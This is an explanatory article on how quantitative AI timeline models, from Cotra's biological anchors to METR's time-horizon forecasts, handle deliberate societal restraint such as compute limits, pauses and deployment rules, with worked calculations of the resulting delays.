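# Deliberate societal restraint in quantitative AI timeline models

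## What timeline models calculate and where restraint can enter

An AI timeline model forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or how fast an economy will grow once it does. Its inputs are measured trends, such as the money companies spend on training AI, and guesses about unmeasured quantities, such as how much more computation a fully capable system would need. Its output is a date or, more often, a probability distribution over dates.

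Most of these models describe what engineers could do, not whether governments, voters or the companies themselves will let them do it. By 2026 that second question was no longer hypothetical. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, described in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Civil nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe, human reproductive cloning and supersonic airliners all faced restrictive laws or public opposition. These cases offer some evidence about how long such resistance takes to form and how much it changes a forecast.

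### From a threshold to a date

The simplest useful timeline model needs three numbers: a quantity's current value, its growth rate, and the level that marks the milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes such a model for the Automated Coder milestone. This is the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The model tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 in August 2026, so the gain over unaided work (uplift minus one) was 1. He guessed that this gain doubles every five months and that the milestone requires an uplift of 20, which is a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

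All three numbers are uncertain. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, after the forecasters corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, from a study by the evaluation group METR. Using that value with the original five-month doubling time gives spring 2030. Larger models account for this uncertainty by giving each input a range and repeating the calculation for thousands of randomly drawn combinations, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation. The results form the probability distribution.

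Figures quoted from such work may be assumptions, model outputs or a forecaster's own judgment. The five-month doubling time is an assumption, and May 2028 is the date the model computes from it and two other assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median, after he weighed a fuller model and other evidence, was November 2027. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the milestone comes after October 2070.

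### Effective compute

Coding uplift is a recent yardstick. The older and more common one is effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used the notion to put hardware growth and algorithmic gains on a single graph. The reason for combining them is that programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a count of operations alone understates progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

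$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the three factors' growth rates. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

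Current figures for hardware and spending come from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research institute Epoch AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that software improves about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes similar estimates, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months.

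| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 3× | 0.48 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Dollars spent on training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Effective compute | about 15.6× | 1.19 |

The hardware and spending rows multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training computation that Epoch AI reports directly. A hypothetical milestone that needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run is four orders of magnitude away. At 1.19 orders of magnitude a year, reaching it would take about 3.4 years, or until spring 2030 if counted from December 2026.

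Real thresholds are much vaguer than that. Davidson guessed that going from AI that can readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them would take four orders of magnitude, and thought anything from one to eight plausible. At the growth rate in the table, that range corresponds to between ten months and nearly seven years. Growth rates also change. AI that helps with research raises them, while finite supplies of money and chips lower them, and much of the disagreement between models is about how strong these two effects are.

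The identity is also a simplification. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a more general form, in which performance is a function of the computing budget, the budget is a function of dollars invested, and both functions improve over time. Davidson's product replaces the performance function with a single multiplier that applies at every scale. The AI Futures Project, which built its own model around effective compute, concedes that treating training computation as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The identity also omits data, which is a practical defect for studying restraint because a law that kept medical records out of AI training, for example, would not correspond to any row in the table.

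### What counts as restraint

Restraint means slowing a technology on purpose, whether by law, public opposition, professional norms or agreement between the actors who could build it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) uses the word more narrowly, for a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, and treats delay as a related but milder measure. The wider sense is more useful for forecasting because a pause that ends after three years still changes the arrival date.

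Deliberate restraint differs from other slowdowns in its purpose. A shortage of memory chips, a retreat by investors, a war that closes a chip factory or a training method that stops improving can each have the same effect in the arithmetic above as a law meant to slow AI. An unplanned slowdown has already happened. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold a year in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The end of that buying rush is enough to explain the slowdown.

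Deliberate restraint differs from other causes of a slowdown even when the curve bends the same way, partly because restraint responds to AI itself. Frightening systems or mass layoffs make it more likely, so its timing depends on the capabilities the model is forecasting, unlike the timing of an earthquake in Taiwan. People can also choose to end restraint, perhaps with idle chips ready to switch on, but they can't choose to end a technical dead end. In real cases, these causes interact. For example, protesters delay a project, which raises its cost and drives investors away. Attributing the whole shortfall to the protesters overstates restraint, while counting only formal bans understates it.

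### Developing AI and deploying it

Limits on development slow the creation of more capable systems, including those a company does not release, while limits on deployment determine who may use a finished system and for what purposes.

The AI Futures Project proposes a limit on AI development that would still let customers use existing models. A company would have to spend at least 70% of its computation on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving its models. This would delay the next model without stopping sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a US proposal that focuses instead on release. A government body, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a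 deadline. Even with a veto, a rule of this type would let the company train the model and use it in-house.

Milestones likewise concern either ability or use. Mainly limits on development would delay a milestone about ability, such as "AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks", while limits on development or use can delay one about use, such as "AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output". Davidson accordingly separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff and expects human caution to slow mainly the impact. He expects shorter lags between ability and use in AI research and chip production, because there are no wary customers there and fewer regulations apply.

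A strict deployment rule eventually slows development too, because lower sales leave less money for training. Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals restricts use in order to slow development. It would let companies use AI in their own research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. The choice of measure can also mislead. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate AI company revenue as one of three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. A ban on selling AI to hospitals would lower revenue and make the estimated date later without changing how well AI writes code.

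### Five treatments of restraint

Modellers have handled restraint in five ways, which act at different points in the calculation.

1. *Left out.* The growth rates come from technology and money alone, and the resulting date holds only if nobody slows AI on purpose. Davidson's model and GATE, a later one from Epoch AI, work like this.
2. *A limit on an input.* The modeller caps or slows one factor of effective compute. In the worked example, holding spending at today's level removes 0.54 from the yearly total and moves the milestone from spring 2030 to early 2033. That assumes software progress carries on as before, which is doubtful if researchers also run short of computation for experiments.
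3. *A probability or a delay.* The technical calculation stays as it is. The modeller then adds a chance that restraint begins, often as a hazard rate (the chance per year, given that it has not begun yet), and a number of years that it lasts.
4. *A bottleneck on use.* AI becomes capable on schedule, but law or custom reserves some tasks for people, and those tasks limit what the whole economy can produce. Growth slows while the capability date stays roughly where it was.
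5. *A chosen pace.* Speed stops being an input. A government, a company or a whole society weighs the benefits of faster AI against its dangers and picks a rate.

The last of these resembles a plan already proposed in industry. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each AI company would adopt "common limits" on measured capability and wait at each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The date of the next AI model would then depend on how quickly monitoring improves, and a timeline model built on effective compute has no variable for that. History is more useful for modeling restraint as a probability or a delay, because past technologies provide some data, though not much, on how often restraint occurred and how long it lasted.

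### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event, such as a coordinated slowdown, does not happen, while an unconditional forecast includes the chance of that event and its effect.

Two forecasters who agree on every assumption can publish different dates without either being wrong. Suppose both expect a milestone in 2028 without a slowdown and in 2034 with one, and both put the chance of a slowdown at 60%. One publishes the date conditional on no slowdown, which is 2028. The other publishes the unconditional median, which is 2034 because more than half the probability is on the slower branch. If both lower the chance of a slowdown to 40%, the unconditional median falls to 2028, the same as if a slowdown were impossible, although the mean date is still more than two years later.

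Readers often cannot tell whether a forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown or assumes there will be none, and sometimes the forecasters have not settled it either. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that its supplementary materials had implied its forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed they were not. It decided to make future forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, because it considered this more informative than guessing at various levels of slowdown. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post calls for a pause. This is consistent, because the forecast would not apply if a pause happened.

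The conditions differ in strictness. "As fast as is technically feasible" rules out even a three-month wait for safety tests that were not technically necessary, while "no substantial deliberate slowdown" probably allows one. Davidson built ordinary testing and gradual release into his personal estimates and excluded only an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. If the milestone has not been reached by 2030, anyone checking these forecasts then will have to decide whether a slowdown took place and whether it was large enough to violate the forecast's condition.

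## Compute-based models that leave restraint out

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025) and the AI Futures Model (December 2025) all calculate when effective compute will reach the level that some AI milestone requires. The later models draw on the earlier ones. None has a variable for deliberate restraint. A user could imitate restraint in any of them by changing inputs such as the growth of spending or the cost of expanding quickly, but how much the date then moves depends heavily on the rest of the model.

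### Biological anchors

Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so she based her estimates on comparisons with biology. If a neural network roughly as powerful as a human brain is enough, the computation needed to train it depends on how many examples it needs and how long it has to work on each one, which Cotra called the horizon length. Lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month increases the computation by about five orders of magnitude. She also compared training more directly with the computation a brain performs while a child grows up and with the computation all nervous systems carried out over evolutionary history. She then weighted the estimates and combined them into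 one probability distribution.

Cotra then projected how fast the affordable amount of effective compute would grow. Software efficiency and computation per dollar would each double about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would climb to around $200 billion and then grow by only 3% a year. The median date was 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later.

Those forecasts are now outdated, mostly because of software. In a retrospective that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on computation per dollar. But both expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%.

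The report excludes restraint only in general terms. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, quoted it in 2022 as not attempting to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". "Exogenous" means coming from outside the system, which describes a pandemic or a war better than a law against AI.

The spending ceiling is the natural stand-in for restraint here. Once spending levels off, Cotra's three trends add up to about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, so a legal ceiling of $20 billion instead of $200 billion would delay the milestone by about four years. A comparison in Davidson's report implies the same rate, since raising the training requirement a thousandfold, from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ operations, moves the biological anchors date from 2050 to 2062.

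With software improving threefold a year, as it actually did, the total is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and the same ceiling causes a delay of only 20 months. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore makes the forecast too late and also makes a spending limit look more than twice as effective as it would be, at least if researchers could keep finding better algorithms on a tenth of the budget.

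### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements and added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of a researcher's job speeds up the research that leads to better AI. At each time step his model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can perform. It then works out how much faster software, chips and the economy improve as a result, and repeats the calculation with the new values.

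The size of that boost depends on the tasks still left to people. If AI automates a share $x$ of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least $1/(1-x)$. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but the unautomated tasks limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for how strong this limit is,

$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \text{boost to output} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

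Automating half of all tasks thus multiplies output by between two and eight.

Spending also rises in response to AI. Davidson expects the relevant actors to "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic potential once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks, weighted by value. After that point, human labour and capital going into chip research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples annually until it reaches a cap. Automation at this level leads investors in the model to spend more, but it prompts no response from voters or legislators.

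Davidson's list of limitations includes "Ignores lags between developing and deploying AIs, and ignores other delays". He also expects AI to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year "unless we purposefully slow down". This condition comes closer to naming restraint, but he does not estimate how likely a slowdown is.

The model's median year for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors median for the same milestone. That estimate is also outdated, since the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the faster growth in computation and algorithmic progress that followed.

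Two inputs to Davidson's model could represent restraint. One is the share of the world's chips that a single training run may use. In a simplified version without automation, takeoff spans four orders of magnitude. Raising the share covers one of them, and the other three take about eight years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If a rule froze the share, covering all four at that rate would take ten years. The rule makes a larger proportional difference when takeoff is shorter. If takeoff spanned only two orders of magnitude, the same freeze would double the time, from two and a half years to five.

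The deployment lag, which is zero in the model, could also represent restraint. A longer lag would postpone the help that partly capable AI gives to research and growth. Davidson's date is earlier than Cotra's, and he attributes about six years of the difference to this help. So with his central parameters, restrictions on use alone could delay full automation by roughly six years at most. They would have to cover AI research and chip production to achieve even that, and he expects regulation to be lightest there.

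### GATE

Davidson described his spending assumptions as "hacky", since nobody in the model decides whether an investment is worth making. *GATE* (2025) models that decision. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, that combines a compute-based account of AI progress with a model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, other capital and research to maximise consumption over time. As AI automates more work, returns on investment rise and the planner invests more. With its median parameters, the model projects full automation of cognitive work in about 2034.

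The planner can't expand production instantly, because *GATE* imposes adjustment costs on both computing and other capital. An adjustment cost is a surcharge that rises with the speed of expansion. The textbook form is

$$\text{surcharge} = \frac{\varphi}{2}\left(\frac{I}{K}\right)^{2} K$$

where $K$ is the existing stock of, say, data centres, $I$ is this year's investment and $\varphi$ sets how costly haste is. Doubling the rate of expansion quadruples the surcharge. In GATE these costs represent practical difficulties in scaling up production, but a user could raise them to imitate slow permits or local opposition to data centres.

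A surcharge would be a poor imitation of a ban. A planner who faces a surcharge pays it whenever the return is high enough, and the return on automating most of an economy is enormous. A planner who expects the higher cost may even start building sooner, to spread the work over more years. Real companies facing a prohibition can do neither, unless they break the law or move.

A more basic limitation is that the planner's objective counts only consumption. Accidents, unemployment and loss of control over AI matter only as far as they reduce consumption, and the model does not simulate these dangers, so any restriction on AI counts as a loss. GATE can be used to estimate how much consumption would be lost through restraint, but the planner never has a reason to choose it. The paper leaves occupational regulation, such as licensing rules that reserve jobs for people, to future work.

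Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* extrapolates current trends and lists tight regulation among the things that could credibly disrupt them.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model covers a narrower subject, software research inside a leading AI company, in more detail. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, along an S-shaped curve. Human and AI programmers together run experiments, at a rate that also depends on how many chips they have for experiments. How much the company learns from those experiments depends on "research taste", the ability to choose promising ones and interpret the results. Research effort $R$ is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, and software efficiency $S$ grows according to

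$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta} R$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If $R$ stays constant, the growth rate of $S$ falls as software improves. But better software also raises effective compute, which improves the AI's research taste and so increases $R$. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than $\beta$ doublings of taste, progress accelerates even if the company buys no more chips. In the December 2025 version, this happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. Freezing a company's computation would slow progress in those simulations, but progress would still accelerate.

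The model's original description lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, but not politics, as reasons why the inputs to AI research might grow more slowly in future. None of the adjustments that Lifland and colleagues describe making to the model's output in August 2026, when they made their forecasts conditional on the fastest feasible progress, concerns politics either. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, and that pace pointed to mid-2027. Halstead thought the model overconfident and cut its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also wondered whether unreliable or misaligned AI would hold back further gains in coding, a technical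 obstacle that outsiders could mistake for a decision to slow down.

The resulting forecasts for the Automated Coder, as Lifland and colleagues published them that month, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

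The long tails do not account for regulation, because the condition on these forecasts excludes it. Unconditional distributions would presumably stretch even further.

The best input for imitating restraint is the projected growth of the leading company's compute. Since August the model has also explicitly simulated that company's main training run, partly to help estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute.

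### The November 2026 forecasts

These forecasts have changed considerably without any change in the politics. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest recent change followed a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In their August model, the probability of such a speedup by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the set.

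The update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A simple extrapolation of research taste puts it in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is treated. Extrapolating AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Rerunning the existing model and keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when simulations also had to match a weaker, 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

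All the update's authors now expect this milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Lifland and Halstead's August medians are therefore out of date, since the Automated Coder comes before the Superhuman AI Researcher in their model.

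Other forecasters found this too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, and adds that collective action by AI companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Going from there to expertise in every field may require data from outside AI companies, and METR's findings are no evidence about how long that takes. If Tadepalli is right, society has more places to apply restraint, because hospitals, courts and employers control much of that data and governments already regulate them.

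Matching simulations to events can also mislead forecasters when companies restrain themselves. Suppose the leading companies agree to pause for part of 2027 and measured progress drops. None of the model's simulations contains a pause, so the new data would best fit those in which good ideas run out quickly or computation is scarce. Unless the forecasters corrected for the pause by hand, they would conclude that AI is harder to build than they had thought and expect slow progress to continue after the companies resumed.

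### Reasons for leaving restraint out

A conditional forecast is easier to reuse because it leaves out the forecaster's own view of politics. Readers who think a pause is likely and readers who think it impossible can start from the same technical estimate and add their own political assumptions. They can also debate computation and algorithms without agreeing on what the US Congress will do.

Forecasts intended to guide policy have another reason to omit restraint. Suppose a government would restrict AI if it expected dangerous systems by 2028, and a forecaster who foresees this publishes a date of 2034. The government sees no urgency and does nothing, and the systems arrive in 2028. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* avoids a similar problem by leaving out government interventions, since policymakers need to "stress test new policy ideas" against futures that don't already contain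 them. Most of the experts consulted nevertheless thought that intervention would be necessary. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also excludes policy, but only that of the UK. This is sensible because British ministers can't choose what the US or China does and would want a forecast of it.

Lack of data is a weaker reason for leaving restraint out. Decades of prices show how fast computation gets cheaper, and no comparable data exist on how fast societies restrict a general-purpose technology. But these models already use many numbers that have little data behind them. Davidson calls his estimate of how much a shortage of physical capital would slow growth a "wild guess", and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses. Leaving restraint out is equivalent to setting it to zero, which is also a guess if anyone reads the result as a prediction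 of what will happen.

### Barnett's objection

Barnett made his objection in reply to Cotra's 2022 update. He argued that AI could transform the economy only by taking over much of management and making decisions that no person approves. He doubted that bureaucrats, politicians, voters and ethics committees would "simply stand idly by". Cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers had spread under fairly light regulation, but nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic engineering of humans had not. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts conditional on no slowdown would have omitted "one of the biggest, most determinative factors of all".

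Barnett also answered two reasons for thinking restraint impossible. The first was that nobody could enforce it. He replied with the central premise of biological anchors: if progress depends on huge amounts of computation, it depends on chip factories that cost billions and that governments can easily control. The models that omit restraint therefore make the assumptions under which it is most practicable. This argument weakens if software can improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, as it does in 38% of those AI Futures simulations. The second reason was that competition between countries would prevent any agreement. He replied that Bertrand Russell had thought only a world government could stop nations from developing and using nuclear weapons, a prediction Barnett thought events had not borne out.

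One reader replied that people stop being impressed by each new AI ability soon after it appears, so serious demands for regulation would come too late. The reader also noted that the technologies societies did restrict had either caused widespread fear, as reactors did, or were barely developed, as human cloning was. AI in 2022 was too developed to resemble cloning and had not caused as much fear as a reactor accident.

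Barnett conceded that a forecast isn't misleading if it states its condition. His objection therefore applies less to the arithmetic than to how people use the results, and it is stronger the further away the forecast date is. Suppose, for illustration, that serious restraint has a 5% chance of beginning in any given year. Over the 30 years between Cotra's report and her original median, the chance that it begins at some point is 79%, so a forecast that leaves it out describes an unlikely world. Over the year or so before the AI Futures Project's current date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the chance is about 5%, which is small compared with the technical uncertainty.

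A constant 5% is surely wrong, because governments are more likely to act as AI becomes more powerful. AI 2027 treats major government intervention as unlikely before a company has automated its research engineers, but predicts that major governments will then "consider extreme moves". On that view, leaving restraint out distorts a forecast of the Automated Coder only slightly and a forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI much more, even if the two dates are only a year apart.

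## From a limit on computing power to a delay in years

Restraint is easiest to add to a timeline model as a limit on computing power, since compute is already an input and a law can set a numerical limit. Converting that limit into a delay in years is harder. The same spending ceiling delayed Cotra's milestone by four years or by 20 months, depending on how fast algorithms improve. A more recent approach estimates the effect of compute from the tasks that AI agents can complete.

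### How compute drives the time horizon

METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. The compute that AI companies used for research and training also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects how time horizons would grow if compute growth slowed.

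Their first equation relates the time horizon $Y$ to effective compute. $C$ is the physical computation that goes into training, and $A$ is the multiplier by which better algorithms increase its value:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

At this stage $F$ can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Companies find better ones by running experiments, which take an amount of compute $E$:

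$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$, as in the AI Futures Model, measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Write $g$ for a growth rate, so that $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the time horizon. Differentiating the first equation gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. The second equation determines $g_A$. Dividing it by $A$ shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If algorithms improved faster than this, ideas would become harder to find more quickly than the experiments expanded, and progress would slow again. With compute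 growing as fast as it has, half of any such gap closes within months.

If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, both grow at a single rate $g$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Both $g_Y$ and $g$ were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so $\gamma$ must have been constant too, which makes $F$ a power law. If $\gamma$ stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

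Compute affects this result in two ways, because it is used both for training and for the experiments that improve algorithms. With the value of about 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for $\lambda/\beta$, the two effects are almost equal. In the simple product, where software efficiency has its own growth rate, software still improved threefold a year when spending was frozen. In this model, a lasting freeze on all research compute would eventually bring software progress close to a halt as well.

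### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether $\gamma$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed AI models that used the same algorithms but differed in training compute. They used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

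The researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The lines flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same body of text, so the largest had less data for its size than a well-planned training run would use. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction error), the share explained rose to 94.9%.

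This is decent support over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and other theories could also produce a constant $\gamma$. A curve in which $\gamma$ falls as compute grows fits slightly better, at 97.2%, and implies longer delays. The spending slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied delays one-week tasks by two years with the straight line and by seven with the curve. If returns are diminishing, each further gain takes more compute, so more of the remaining work falls in the period of slow growth.

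### From a company's budget to a law

Whitfill and colleagues derived the slowdown from OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending to 2030. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the computation a dollar buys would keep increasing at its historical rate. On those assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for AI that completes them 80% of the time, because more of the progress it needs comes after 2028.

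Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect slower growth in compute, neither of which involves deliberate restraint: investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, and larger projects take longer to build. But the final equation includes only the growth rate of compute, not its cause, so a law that produced the same growth rate would produce the same delay, provided it slowed training and experiments equally.

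A law limiting chips would probably be a little less effective than a budget squeeze of the same size, because a company that runs short of money also hires fewer researchers, whereas a limit on chips leaves the researchers at work. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that if staff grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, halving compute growth alone would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%, which is close enough to 50% for most purposes.

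Estimating the delay a law causes also requires a forecast of compute growth without the law. If a shortage of money would have cut growth to twofold a year anyway, a law that permits twofold growth adds no delay. Measuring the delay against the old exponential trend would attribute to the law a slowdown caused by the shortage of money.

### An update to November 2026

The 2029 date for one-month tasks now looks too late. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. A work-month is 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings. At the current pace, models would reach it in about nine months, around September 2027. If compute growth halved now and the doubling time rose to 7.2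 months, they would reach it in 19 months, in mid-2028.

Halving the growth of compute therefore causes a delay of nine or ten months here, compared with the four-year delay from 2029 to 2033. Under the proportional rule, halving growth from today doubles the remaining time, which is already short for one-month tasks.

The starting time horizon is less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

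| Present time horizon | Months to one-month tasks at current pace | With compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours (2.3 times METR's figure) | 5 | 10 |
| 27 hours (METR's figure) | 9 | 19 |
| 12 hours (METR's figure divided by 2.3) | 14 | 28 |

METR's tasks may also not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so ordinary research work would lag behind METR's tasks by a year and a half at METR's pace, or by three years with compute growth halved. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October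 2026, which would make the lag longer.

METR's new pace also fits the theory poorly. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by ten. If the time horizon simply followed compute, compute growth should have sped up in the same proportion. But Epoch AI's figures show training compute growing at its usual rate and the capacity of newly sold AI chips growing more slowly than in 2023. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. Companies could expand that stage quickly while it was still a small part of their compute. The post predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of spending, but METR's November figures do not yet show a slowdown. If this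 explanation is right, compute still determines the long-run trend, but the proportional rule is a poor guide over a year or two.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues' main equations have no term for researchers, human or artificial. This simplifies the algebra but also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If that process began, the proportional rule would no longer hold.

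It could fail gradually before then. In the version with labour, researchers supply about two thirds of the input to algorithmic progress and experimental compute supplies one third. Halving compute growth still removes 45% of progress because staff numbers grow slowly. If AI agents made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year while compute grew fivefold, the same equation would give a loss of only about 30%. The agents run on chips too, so a limit on all research compute would also restrict their number, but a limit on the size of training runs would not.

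This may already have started. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up as a wide range, 1.3 to 3 times, but METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. That part did not come from extra chips, so anyone applying a rule based on the 2019–2025 trend would attribute it to the wrong input.

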